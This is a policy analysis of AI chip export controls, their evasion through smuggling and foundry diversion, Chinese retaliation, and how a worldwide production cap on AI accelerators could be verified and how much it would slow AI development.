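The United States first restricted high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in December 2024, two years after it restricted AI processors. The new rule covered memory made abroad, so it applied to SK Hynix and Samsung as well as Micron. It came out on 2 December, and companies had until the end of the month to comply with some parts, including the HBM restrictions.

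Chinese buyers had been expecting the export restrictions on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for months. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that they had stockpiled about 13 million HBM stacks, most of them from Samsung. Huawei's Ascend 910C accelerator needs eight stacks, so this was enough for about 1.6 million accelerators. SemiAnalysis also reported that intermediaries got around the rule, which did not cover memory already packaged with a processor. They had HBM attached to a cheap processor with weak solder, then shipped the package to China so the buyer could remove the memory.

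By September 2025, SemiAnalysis considered high-bandwidth memory (HBM) the main limit on Huawei's output. So the control worked, but it took nine months before the shortage became clear.

### How many chips got through

The largest known diversion happened through ordinary orders placed with TSMC. In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B accelerator and found a processor made by TSMC. Patel and colleagues wrote that month that Huawei had obtained "thousands" of advanced wafers through the Chinese chip designers Bitmain and Sophgo, and that TSMC didn't check its customers carefully enough. They didn't explain how they got that number.

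Later estimates were higher. In March 2025, CSIS researchers reported, citing government officials, that TSMC had made more than 2 million of these processors. SemiAnalysis later put the number at 2.9 million. If a wafer holds about 80 processors this large, Huawei would have needed 25,000 wafers for 2 million of them, or 0.2 per cent of the around 13 million wafers TSMC ships a year. The Ascend 910C joins two processors in one package, so 2 million would be enough for up to a million accelerators. A diversion too small to show in a foundry's total output can therefore add substantially to the supply of AI chips.

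Estimates of smuggled Nvidia chips are less certain. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because its researchers relied on press reports and other public evidence. The *Financial Times* estimated from sales contracts, company filings and interviews with people in the trade that at least $1 billion of Nvidia's restricted processors reached China in three months of 2025.

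Court cases give a lower bound on the number of smuggled chips. In December 2025 the US Department of Justice announced that it had broken up a network that exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips, or roughly 5,000 chips at about $30,000 each. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers after U.S. export rules* repeats a much higher figure of 1.5 million from unnamed sources, but gives no basis for it.

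The middle estimate for 2024 is more than the 100,000 chips that *If Anyone Builds It* says a cutting-edge model requires. The smuggled chips went to many buyers, so they weren't necessarily used to train such a model. Patel and colleagues thought China had enough chips in 2024, from all sources, to build the world's largest training cluster, but had spread them over many smaller ones.

Chinese companies could also use restricted chips without importing them by renting time in data centres abroad, which appeared to be legal for several years. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips as data centres there served customers in China.

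### The rule of November 2026

In November 2026 the United States tried to close all these routes at once. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires data centres, foreign foundries and chip exporters to investigate their customers, including who owns or controls them. It took effect on 19 November, three days after its release.

For foundries, the rule builds on one from January 2025, which followed the discovery of Huawei's orders at TSMC. The earlier rule makes fabs presume that any processor made with a 16- or 14-nanometre process, or a newer one, is a data-centre AI chip and so needs a licence, unless someone shows otherwise. It doesn't matter what the customer says the chip is for.

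The 2025 rule offered several ways to overcome the presumption. The US government could approve or authorise the designer, or the fab or an approved packaging company could attest to the features of the finished chip, for example that it had fewer than 30 billion transistors (an H100 has 80 billion). The new rule removes the attestation routes for designers with headquarters or parent companies in China and several dozen other countries. It also requires a licence to send a data-centre chip anywhere in the world if the designer is neither approved nor authorised (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). The fab therefore now has to check the design and also find out who is behind it, which TSMC failed to do with Sophgo.

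TSMC acted almost immediately, and by 20 November it was halting affected orders unless customers obtained American licences. This would limit most Chinese designers to 28- and 40-nanometre processes, according to The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026). Samsung also suspended some deliveries, according to Asianet Newsable's *TSMC, Samsung Reportedly Suspend Some Chip Deliveries To Chinese Customers*.

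The rule also affected many chips unrelated to AI. The suspensions included some phone processors, which use the same processes as AI chips, although an industry insider expected the United States to license them. Tom's Hardware reports that TSMC also held back orders from some non-Chinese designers. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) points out that Israeli designers can't qualify as authorised, so those without prior approval face immediate disruption.

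A cap on AI processors alone would run into the same problem. A broad presumption catches more disguised accelerators but delays more chips for phones and cars. The American rule at least shows that a large foundry can sort its orders this way at a few days' notice, if it is willing to halt doubtful orders before investigating them.

The rule requires a licence to send a chip to a foreign data centre that provides Chinese companies with more than a set amount of computing power. National Law Review calculates that 758 H100s would exceed the limit. Companies can't avoid the limit by spreading the work over linked data centres. The rule doesn't cover data centres in the United States, so Chinese companies may still be able to rent chips there.

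None of this reduces the number of chips TSMC may make. In January 2026, the United States began to consider licences for some AI chips to China case by case instead of presuming refusal, and it added the nearest thing to a quantity limit in American export policy. A seller's shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what it ships to customers in the United States (Federal Register, 2026). This condition protects an American lead but doesn't limit growth. If American customers received 2 million of a chip, China could receive 1 million, and if American purchases doubled, so could China's.

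### How China retaliated

China first restricted materials, requiring licences from August 2023 for exports of gallium and germanium, both used in chipmaking. Recorded exports fell to zero that month, then partly recovered as officials issued licences. On 3 December 2024, the day after the United States announced its HBM controls, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to America.

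Some supplies got around this embargo too. Between December 2024 and April 2025 the United States imported more than 3,800 tonnes of antimony oxides from Thailand and Mexico, almost as much as in the previous three years combined, according to customs data that Reuters analysed. Neither country mines much antimony, so much of it was probably Chinese. In November 2025 China suspended the ban for about a year as part of a trade truce.

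Rare earths gave China more leverage. In April 2025, during a dispute over tariffs, it began requiring export licences for seven of these metals and for magnets containing them. By May its magnet exports had fallen to about a quarter of their level a year earlier. Ford closed a plant in Chicago for a week, and Suzuki stopped making one of its models. In July the United States allowed Nvidia to resume selling its H20 chip to China, three months after restricting sales, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the decision to an agreement on magnets.

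In October 2025 China announced its own version of the foreign direct product rule. Foreign companies would need its permission to export goods that contained even small amounts of Chinese rare earths, and it would review applications for exports related to advanced chips case by case. It suspended these controls a month later under the same truce.

In return, the United States suspended a September 2025 rule that had extended its trade blacklist to companies at least half-owned by those already on it. The rule would have covered many of the adjacent fabs that Patel and colleagues described, so China had used its control of one set of materials to keep open a gap in the controls on another. The suspension began in November 2025, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs it to 10 January 2027.

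### Nexperia

The same dispute affected the Dutch chipmaker Nexperia, which makes cheap chips that carmakers use by the hundred in each vehicle. Its Chinese owner, Wingtech, had been on the American blacklist since December 2024, so the ownership rule of September 2025 would have covered Nexperia too. On 30 September, a day after the United States announced that rule, the Dutch government took the power to block Nexperia's major decisions, saying it feared Wingtech would move technology and production out of Europe.

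China responded within four days by banning exports from Nexperia's plant in Dongguan. The company made many of its wafers in Europe but sent about 70 per cent of the resulting chips to China for packaging, so most of its supply stopped. By the end of October, Honda had halted a factory in Mexico for lack of parts. China relaxed the ban in November, and the Dutch government suspended its order on 19 November, though the Dutch and Chinese halves of the company remained in dispute.

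The Netherlands had acted against one maker of simple chips and lost control of the outcome in less than two months. It could expect something similar if it stopped ASML's exports over China's objections. Carmakers would again suffer before AI companies did, and they would lobby their governments to give in. A Chinese embargo on gallium or other chip materials might even help enforce a production limit by making accelerators harder to produce, but it would also make phones and cars harder to produce, which most supporters of a pause want to avoid. If China were a party to the limit, as Scher and colleagues propose, it would have much less reason to retaliate.

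### From denying one country to limiting everyone

All these controls left the world's chipmakers free to sell to other customers. TSMC found buyers to replace Huawei, Lam did the same for its Chinese customer, and the world's output of accelerators kept growing. A worldwide production cap would remove this option and, as the table shows, change what evasion could achieve.

| Way round the controls | When they deny chips to one country | Under a worldwide production cap |
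|---|---|---|
| Ordering from a foundry through a front company | Gives the target chips meant for others | Adds nothing if the cap counts every accelerator the foundry makes |
| Smuggling finished chips | Increases the target's stock | Moves existing chips between owners without adding to the total |
| Renting chips abroad | Gives the target computing power | No need for it, because the cap doesn't restrict who may use chips |
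| Designing a chip just below the threshold | Gives the target a slightly weaker chip | Adds to the total, and every designer has a reason to try it |
| Stockpiling before the start | Delays the effect on the target | Delays the effect on everyone |
| Building fabs outside the controls | Supplies the target's own market | Supplies buyers anywhere who can't get chips legally |

The first two rows are evidence for a cap. Nearly all the diverted chips came from legal production, and smugglers could hide 140,000 of them because factories were making millions. If accelerator production stopped completely, a new Nvidia chip could come only from an illegal source. A partial cap would leave some legal supply, but enforcers would have to count the chips leaving factories rather than trace every buyer. Under the MIRI draft, enforcers would still need to know where the chips went, because the draft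 also restricts their use.

The bottom rows are less encouraging. China's buyers were only one group of customers, and most of the industry gained little by helping them. Under a cap, the buyers who together now spend about $225 billion a year on accelerators would all want more than they could legally buy, and foundries and memory makers would have idle equipment that could supply them. Higher prices would reward people who relabelled accelerators as graphics or phone chips. CXMT's memory and Nvidia's A800 suggest that companies would exploit any weakness in the definition of a restricted chip, and that regulators would need about a year to correct it.

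Governments might also loosen a cap on chip production. The United States eased some controls on China when Nvidia or magnet makers gave it enough reason, and a cap that left its own developers short of chips would be harder to maintain than those controls. The cases are therefore good evidence that TSMC and its peers will obey an order quickly, but much weaker evidence that governments will keep the order in place.

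A limit on chip production would be especially hard to enforce in the early months. Huawei, the Chinese memory buyers and ASML's Chinese customers all bought heavily before the controls could stop them. If factories were making 4 million accelerators a year, a grace period like the 120 days TSMC received in 2020 would let them make another 1.3 million, even if they didn't speed up. A coalition could prevent much of this by counting production from the day negotiations began and subtracting any excess from later quotas. A complete stop would have no later quotas, so it would have to start almost as soon as governments announced it.

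## Whether a production limit could be verified

Governments that agreed to limit chip production would want to check each other's compliance. Almost all the evidence on whether they could comes from feasibility studies, in which researchers work out on paper what inspectors could do. Nobody appears to have run a trial in which inspectors counted a factory's output of AI chips. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* (2026), by the hardware engineering firm Amodo, describes two of the few known pilots, both of which check how owners use their chips. Amodo is building a system on a rack of Nvidia H200s that would rerun declared work to see whether the owner had described it truthfully. The start-up Lucid Computing runs racks of H100s as a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the monitoring.

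The Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* concludes that states could verify many AI agreements without speculative new technology. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, assessed 20 mechanisms and found that those most needed for treaties, such as tamper-resistant meters inside the chips, are the least developed. Inspectors could verify a production cap without these mechanisms, because they would need to count chips but not know what the chips were computing.

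### Counting at the fab and the packaging plant

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) notes that cutting-edge AI chips come from fewer than 20 fabs. Governments would declare these fabs, along with the HBM and packaging plants, and admit inspectors to all of them. The inspectors would count the wafers each fab processed, the processors that passed testing, the HBM stacks delivered and the accelerators that left the packaging plant. They would also enter each accelerator's serial number in a register.

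They could then compare the counts, much as nuclear inspectors account for uranium. For each component:

unexplained difference = opening stock + deliveries − amount used − scrap − closing stock

The number of chips counted should exactly match the number recorded. Nuclear inspectors have to allow for measurement error because they weigh and sample powders and liquids. Chips come in whole units, so a discrepancy would more likely mean that somebody had made a mistake or lied.

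The packaging plant is the best place to count AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90 per cent of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2025, but only about 12 per cent of its advanced logic chips. An inspector at a CoWoS plant would therefore see mostly AI accelerators, while an inspector at a fab would have to pick them out from a much larger number of phone and PC processors.

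Arms control offers a partial precedent. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors stood at the gates of former missile plants and could weigh, and sometimes X-ray, vehicles large enough to carry a missile, but they didn't go inside the plants. Scher and colleagues note that inspecting chips this way is harder, because their function isn't obvious from the outside. Inspectors would probably have to enter the chip plants or open packages, and TSMC would worry about its trade secrets.

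### A worked reconciliation

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a country may make 175,000 accelerators in a quarter. Each accelerator has one processor and six HBM stacks, and stocks of both are the same at the end of the quarter as at the start. The firms report these figures:

| Item | Reported number | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers processed | 4,000 | Fab |
| Processors on those wafers, at 60 each | 240,000 | Fab |
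| Processors that passed testing | 180,000 | Fab |
| Processors rejected | 60,000 | Fab |
| Accelerators finished | 171,000 | Packaging plant |
| Accelerators ruined in packaging | 9,000 | Packaging plant |
| HBM stacks delivered and used | 1,122,000 | HBM makers |

The processor counts match, since 171,000 finished accelerators and 9,000 ruined ones account for all 180,000 good processors. But those accelerators needed only 1,080,000 HBM stacks, 42,000 fewer than the HBM makers delivered. The extra stacks are enough for 7,000 more accelerators.

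There may be an innocent explanation, such as the packaging plant breaking some stacks and failing to record them. But the fab might also have listed 7,000 good processors as rejects, and the plant might have packaged them in secret. In that case, the real output would be 178,000, which is over the quota.

The fab could hide this just by reporting a yield of 75 per cent instead of 77.9 per cent. Yields differ between designs and usually improve with practice, so an inspector who saw only the fab's figures might not notice. Inspectors would therefore want the fab to keep its rejected processors and destroy them under supervision. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty similarly counts a broken AI chip as a working one until inspectors have certified its destruction.

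The comparison works best when the records come from companies in different countries. To hide 7,000 accelerators, TSMC would need help from a memory maker in South Korea or the United States. A country that made its own processors, memory and packages could alter all three sets of records to match. China is the most likely to be in that position, so inspectors there would have to do more of the counting themselves.

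Outsiders can already make a rough version of this comparison. Epoch AI publishes quarterly estimates of the logic wafers, CoWoS wafers and HBM that the four designers used in 2024 and 2025. The logic and CoWoS estimates cover only TSMC's production. With these estimates, outsiders might detect a very large discrepancy at TSMC, but they would not detect 7,000 extra accelerators or learn anything about Huawei's output.

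### Evidence from outside the factory

A government might also run an undeclared fab. The best defence is to track the equipment such a fab would need. ASML knows where it has delivered its EUV machines, and inspectors could check that they are still there. Scher and Thiergart think tracking key equipment could probably prevent secret chip production for years, unless other ways of making the chips became practical.

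Customs records provide another check. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, suggest comparing a shipment's export licence with the invoice, the carrier's tracking data and the warehouse's record of what arrived. They were writing about American export controls, but they expect the methods to be useful for international agreements too. They rate the effectiveness of document checks as low, because people can forge documents, and that of on-site inspections as high.

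Inspections of data centres could also help to enforce a production cap. If an inspector found a recently made accelerator whose serial number wasn't in the register, some factory must have made it without reporting it. Inspectors wouldn't need to check every chip. If a share p of the accelerators at a site is unregistered, the chance of finding at least one in a random sample of n is:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

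If 2 per cent of chips were unregistered, inspectors who checked a sample of 150 would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. If only 0.1 per cent were unregistered, they would need a sample of about 3,000 for the same chance.

This assumes the serial numbers are genuine. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The alleged scheme included showing inspectors dummy servers with copied labels and serial numbers, and having one defendant pose as an assistant from a local law firm. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check the identity of the people they meet, look for signs of tampering on the labels and make sure the equipment works.

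Governments could monitor a closed fab from a distance. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) suggests using satellite images and electricity data. A permanent closure should be easy to confirm, because power use would collapse and deliveries would stop. A fab that its owner hoped to reopen would be harder to judge, since the owner would probably keep the cleanroom's air filters and cooling running. A fab that had switched to phone chips would look much the same from space as before. Inspectors would need to visit these fabs, or fit cameras and seals to the machines. The International Atomic Energy Agency already does this at nuclear sites, with over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals.

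Verification also requires a way to decide when to investigate. AMC Insights (2026) proposes an inspection body, modelled on the one for chemical weapons, that would monitor data on power grids and semiconductor exports. An anomaly in the computing data would automatically trigger an inspection, without any state having to make an accusation, because governments have tended not to demand special inspections when the suspected violator has a powerful ally. That reluctance would matter a great deal in an agreement led by the United States and China.

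### New chips, hidden chips and misuse

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcing an AI agreement into three tasks. Governments have to make sure that all new chips go to monitored sites, find existing chips that owners have hidden, and stop people from misusing the chips at monitored sites. A production cap by itself depends only on controlling new chips. An agreement that also limited training, like the MIRI draft, would require all three.

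They ask how much harder each task would become if better algorithms let a violator build a dangerous model with fewer chips. They expect control of new chips to remain manageable. Inspectors could follow every accelerator from the fab to its data centre whether a violator needed 100,000 or 1,000, although the smaller number would be easier to steal in transit. If tracking failed, governments could still halt production.

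Koopmanschap and Barten are not very worried about secret fabs at present, because a plant that can make frontier chips is too large and complex to build covertly. A simpler plant might be enough if a violator needed less computing power, but Koopmanschap and Barten expect that even this plant would be easier to find than a data centre big enough to use its chips.

They also think governments could prevent misuse at monitored sites. Inspectors would watch each chip there and could cut the power if they couldn't tell what the chips were doing.

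They expect finding hidden chips to be the first task to become impossible. A small data centre uses less power than a large one, needs less cooling and employs fewer people, so it is harder to distinguish from an ordinary building. There are also many more buildings to search. Deliberate concealment also makes the search harder.

Many more chips can be traced through sales and company records. Epoch AI counts 20.2 million frontier AI chips, of which 15.7 million, or 78 per cent, can be traced to the company that owns them. Epoch attributes about 1.1 million of the rest to China and about 3.4 million to other owners, some of them known small companies and some unknown. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could probably trace many of these too, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. That is ten times the number that *If Anyone Builds It* gives for training a cutting-edge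 model, though one group would have to hold the chips to use them that way.

Knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch has identified the data centres for just 15 per cent of the chips, although it looked only for large sites. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that chips will become harder to bring under control as more of them go to small owners. It suggests that governments limit direct sales to small buyers and encourage those buyers to rent computing power from large data centres instead.

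A production cap could work even if governments never found hidden chips. But someone caught with illegally made accelerators could claim they were made before the cap. A register of existing chips, drawn up when the cap began, would make that claim much harder to defend. The MIRI draft would require members to submit such a register and update it at least every 90 days.

Koopmanschap and Barten assume that governments carry out the measures properly, and they don't examine how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. Their analysis covers only AI accelerators, not consumer graphics cards or ordinary processors.

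### What counts as an AI chip

Governments have to agree on which chips are AI chips before inspectors can count them. Scher and Thiergart use the definition in American export controls, which depends on a chip's performance, its performance density and whether its maker markets it for data centres. The marketing test is easy to evade, since a company can sell the same chip under another description.

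The usual measure of performance is total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = operations per second, in trillions × number of bits in each operation's inputs

An H100 performs 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 15,824. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for gamers, has a TPP of about 5,285, about a third as much. The United States brought the card under its export controls in 2023, and Nvidia then made a slightly slower version for China. Many new laptops also have a processor section for AI. Microsoft's standard for an AI laptop is 40 trillion operations a second, usually on 8-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of 320, about a fiftieth of the H100's.

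A limit low enough to include every chip with AI functions would cover most new phones and laptops. If governments set the limit just below the H100, companies could build AI servers from graphics cards. These cards are worse for training large models because they exchange data with one another more slowly, but Koopmanschap and Barten warn that new training methods could reduce this disadvantage. Barnett and colleagues give the technology for monitoring or restricting consumer computing their lowest readiness grade.

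Scher and colleagues' limit for data centres, 16 H100s, applies to the combined performance of all the chips in a cluster that could train or run AI, so they don't have to separate AI chips from other chips. About 48 RTX 4090s would reach this limit. But the method doesn't work for a production cap, because a chipmaker can't know which cluster a chip will join. A cap needs a definition that inspectors can apply to a single chip, and the MIRI draft leaves the details to an annex.

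Checking for HBM would identify most AI accelerators and few other products, but it would miss some AI chips. Groq's first AI chip stored data in 230 megabytes of memory built into the processor, and GlobalFoundries made it with an older 14-nanometre process. It needed neither HBM nor CoWoS, so a cap enforced only at HBM and packaging plants would have missed it.

A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 70 gigabytes. It fits on a single H100, which has 80 gigabytes of HBM, but would need more than 300 of Groq's chips, which have no HBM. Groq also designed its chips to run models rather than train them. Chips without HBM are therefore a limited problem today, but a cap on HBM would give companies a strong reason to improve them.

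Cerebras, another American company, also builds memory into its processors, each of which takes up almost a whole wafer. One of these processors has as much computing power as dozens of H100s, but a quota on the number of chips would count it as a single chip. This is another reason to limit total computing power instead.

A workable definition would probably combine limits on performance, memory speed and the connections between chips. It would not depend on whether a chip used high-bandwidth memory (HBM) or on how a company described its product. Governments would need to revise the definition often, as the United States has had to with its own rules.

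### Checking a stop and checking a quota

Barnett and colleagues give the verified shutdown of a fab their highest readiness rating, meaning they see no technological obstacle. They give a medium rating to inspections of working fabs, such as checks that a fab makes only a permitted number of chips or only approved designs. They claim that rival states could verify a complete halt to AI chip production "with ease".

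A production stop that left the fabs open would be harder to check than Barnett and colleagues suggest. Their view is plausible if the fabs close completely, but governments would surely want to keep them open to make phone and PC processors. Inspectors would then have to monitor the fabs even under a ban, as Scher and colleagues accept.

A complete ban on making AI accelerators would be easier to check than a quota, because any new accelerator would be illegal and inspectors wouldn't have to argue about yields or stocks. If CoWoS packaging lines also closed, inspectors could use cameras to confirm that they were idle. Makers of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) would have few lawful customers left, so large deliveries would attract attention.

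Small errors also matter more under a quota than under a complete stop. If factories were allowed to make 4 million accelerators a year and inspectors missed 1 per cent, 40,000 would go uncounted annually. After two and a half years, the total would reach 100,000, which *If Anyone Builds It* estimates is enough to train a cutting-edge model. Under a complete stop, a violator would have to run a secret supply chain to make that many.

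Governments that wanted a quota could start by halting production, because inspectors could confirm that packaging lines were idle long before they had tested a full system of counts and registers. Each plant could then reopen once inspectors were able to count its output reliably. The MIRI draft takes this approach to plants that inspectors can't yet monitor.

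## How much a production stop would slow AI

A production stop would leave developers with the accelerators they already have. No government has ever cut off the supply of AI chips to everyone at once, so researchers can only model or estimate how much this would slow AI development. The slowdown would depend on how many chips are in service, how much AI progress comes from adding more, and what developers would do once they could not buy any.

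### The stock that a stop would leave

Some AI chips are many times more powerful than others, so Epoch AI measures the stock in H100-equivalents. It divides the number of 8-bit calculations a chip can do each second by the H100's figure, which makes one of Google's TPUv7 chips worth about 2.3 H100s. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The 20.2 million "chips" that Koopmanschap and Barten cite appear to be H100-equivalents from the same count, not physical chips. Most of the figures underlying these estimates could be wrong by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*.

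The stock tripled during 2025 and has kept growing quickly. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023 it grew about sixfold. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between two generations of Nvidia chips. Epoch has not published a newer total, but it estimates that capacity grew by a factor of 2.6 in the past year. At that rate, the stock would reach about 52 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026.

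Buyers need time to install chips. Epoch estimates that about 16 million of the 20 million were running at the end of 2025 if installation took three months, and about 12 million if it took six. If production had stopped then, the computing power in operation would still have grown by 25 to 67 per cent over the next three to six months.

Epoch AI estimates that five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71 per cent of this stock at the end of 2025. Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), but that figure excludes smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that the smuggled chips amount to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents. Its middle estimate is 660,000, or about a third of all the computing power in China. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*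 infers a higher total for China, about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, from what Chinese AI companies appear to need.

Since 2022, 72 per cent of new AI computing power has gone to sites in the United States and about 10 per cent to sites in China, including the chips China makes itself. A worldwide production stop would preserve this sevenfold American lead, though any chips China made outside the agreement would narrow it.

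### A simple model of the slowdown

Suppose the compute used for the largest training runs grows fivefold each year, and algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for any given capability to a third each year. Effective compute, which combines the two, then grows 15-fold a year. If production stopped and training compute stayed flat, effective compute would only triple each year. A capability that required a 225-fold increase would then take almost five years instead of two.

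The general rule uses natural logarithms (ln), because these factors multiply from year to year:

time with a stop ÷ time without a stop = 1 + ln g ÷ ln a

This is a rough calculation, not a published forecast. It treats more compute and better algorithms as interchangeable and assumes that a production stop would not affect algorithmic progress.

Epoch AI has used 5 for *g*. Its more recent analysis gives a trend of 4 to 5, but includes little data on the leading companies' closed models after early 2025. Estimates of *a* vary far more. *The Closing Window* cites studies that put the annual reduction in the compute needed for a given capability at 3-fold to 60-fold. The table shows how many times longer a capability would take to arrive after a stop.

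| Growth in training compute without a stop | Algorithms improve 3× a year | 10× a year | 60× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5× a year | 2.5 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 4× a year | 2.3 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 2.6× a year | 1.9 | 1.4 | 1.2 |

The bottom row uses the growth rate of the world's stock of AI compute, which frontier developers can't outgrow indefinitely. Epoch estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic used 15 to 20 per cent of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. If they began with 20 per cent and grew a third faster than the total, they would have about 80 per cent within five years. After that, their compute could grow only as fast as chip production allowed. A production stop would then reduce their growth by less, because it would have slowed even without one.

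Growth might slow even earlier because larger projects take longer. Developers can rent a few thousand chips almost at once, but a new data centre takes one to two years and a new cutting-edge fab takes four to five. Epoch's best guess is that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the time between planning a project and using it, which would delay the first trillion-dollar cluster from about 2030 to about 2035. OpenAI showed little sign of such a slowdown in 2025, when its computing power roughly quadrupled for the second year running.

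The model's results are close to an informal guess from an online discussion that ending all production of processors and GPUs would make AI timelines 1.3 to 3 times longer and add no more than a few years. The guess came without a calculation, so the match only weakly supports the model. *What if we stopped making GPUs for a bit?*, a short forum post, suggests that a voluntary stop by the industry's leaders might delay AI by "a few months or a year", or perhaps not at all. The model gives a delay of a few months for a capability that is only a year away, if algorithms improve 60-fold a year.

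### Moving chips from users to training

Training compute could keep growing for a while after a stop, because developers could move chips to training from other uses. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly in 2025 between research and development and inference (running finished models for users). If OpenAI stopped serving its billion or so users, it could double its research and development compute. At a growth rate of fivefold a year, that doubling equals about five months of growth.

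The largest training runs could grow more than that, since most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments instead of final training runs. Epoch thinks frontier developers could keep increasing training compute fivefold each year for another one to two years by giving training a larger share of their chips. But this assumes their total compute also grows. If the total grew 2.2 times a year, as Epoch estimated for OpenAI, training's share would have to grow only 2.3 times a year. If the total didn't grow, the share would have to grow fivefold each year, and developers could keep that up for about half as long, or six months to a year.

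Developers could also take over chips that other companies now use. Epoch's middle estimates for the end of 2025 give OpenAI 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI lab 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. These five had about 6.1 million, well under half of the roughly 16 million in operation. The remaining chips served smaller developers, scientists, cloud customers and the systems that choose posts and adverts on social media.

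Chips already go to whoever will pay the most for them. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. The hourly price of renting a GPU has risen about 30 per cent this year. If nobody could buy new chips, the price would probably rise much further, and smaller users would lose their chips to frontier developers.

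If all five labs divided their compute as OpenAI did, they used about 3.1 million H100-equivalents for research and development at the end of 2025. Giving them all 20 million that chipmakers had sold by then would have increased this 6.5 times, equal to about 14 months of growth at the usual rate. That is a rough limit on how long moving chips to research and development could delay the full effect of a stop, and reaching it would have meant switching off every chatbot and every other use of AI chips. Developers wouldn't go nearly that far, because paying users fund much of their research. A delay of several months to a year seems more realistic, although a lab could extend it by moving its experiment chips into one huge training run.

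### Whether better algorithms need more chips

The model assumes that algorithms would improve as fast after a stop as before it. But researchers find better algorithms partly by training many small models and comparing them, and a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one. Epoch expects that slower growth in compute would mean fewer or smaller experiments, which would make new methods harder to find.

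All the estimates of algorithmic progress come from years when researchers' supply of chips was growing. Nobody has measured how fast algorithms improve when the number of chips is fixed. If a stop halved the pace of algorithmic progress, every figure in the table above would double. The delay for g = 5 would then be 4.9-fold at the slow end of the range for algorithms and 2.8-fold at the fast end.

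A stop might not harm research much, though. Researchers would still have tens of millions of H100-equivalents to compete for, far more than they had when they discovered most of today's methods. Companies that couldn't buy chips would also have more reason to look for ways to use less compute. Epoch doesn't expect progress to hit a "wall" if growth in compute slows, since companies can continue to do research and train new models with a fixed amount of compute.

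The slowdown would also depend on how developers divided their existing chips between training runs and experiments. If they moved chips from experiments to training, they would get a better model sooner but find fewer improvements for the next one.

### AI systems as researchers

AI systems could greatly weaken the effect of a production stop if they took over AI research. As *The Closing Window* points out, training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs, but running a copy takes only a few. A company could therefore run thousands of copies on the chips it already had to develop better algorithms, without first needing a larger training run.

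Developers are moving in this direction. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices outside customers pay, was recently doubling about every month. This measures how much researchers use the agents, not how much the research improved. Growth at that rate also couldn't continue for long on a fixed stock of chips, since twelve monthly doublings would multiply use about 4,000 times.

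New hardware has been increasing the number of agents that a given amount of computing power can run. Epoch estimates that the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. The larger figure also accounts for memory and the connections between chips, which matter a great deal for running agents. A production stop would end this source of growth.

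Automation would therefore make chips more important in one respect, because a production stop would limit the number of AI researchers, while it doesn't change the number of human ones. AI researchers could exceed that limit only by improving their own efficiency. Suppose they learned to run twice as many copies on the same chips. If the next doubling took less than twice as much research, it would arrive sooner, and progress would accelerate without any new hardware. If it took more, progress would slow down. Nobody knows which would happen, and experiments would still need some of the chips.

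*The Closing Window* concludes that governments would probably have to restrict some AI research to restrain progress for more than a few months. It also warns that rules aimed at human researchers would be far less effective once AI systems could do the research. A production stop would therefore probably achieve more if it began before developers had such systems.

### An ageing stock

A production stop would slow AI more as existing chips wore out, but probably not by much more in the first few years. Epoch, which does not subtract retired chips from its count, says that AI hardware generally lasts several years and that the exact lifetime is disputed. If the stock of chips has been growing by a factor of 2.6 a year, about 85 per cent of it is less than two years old.

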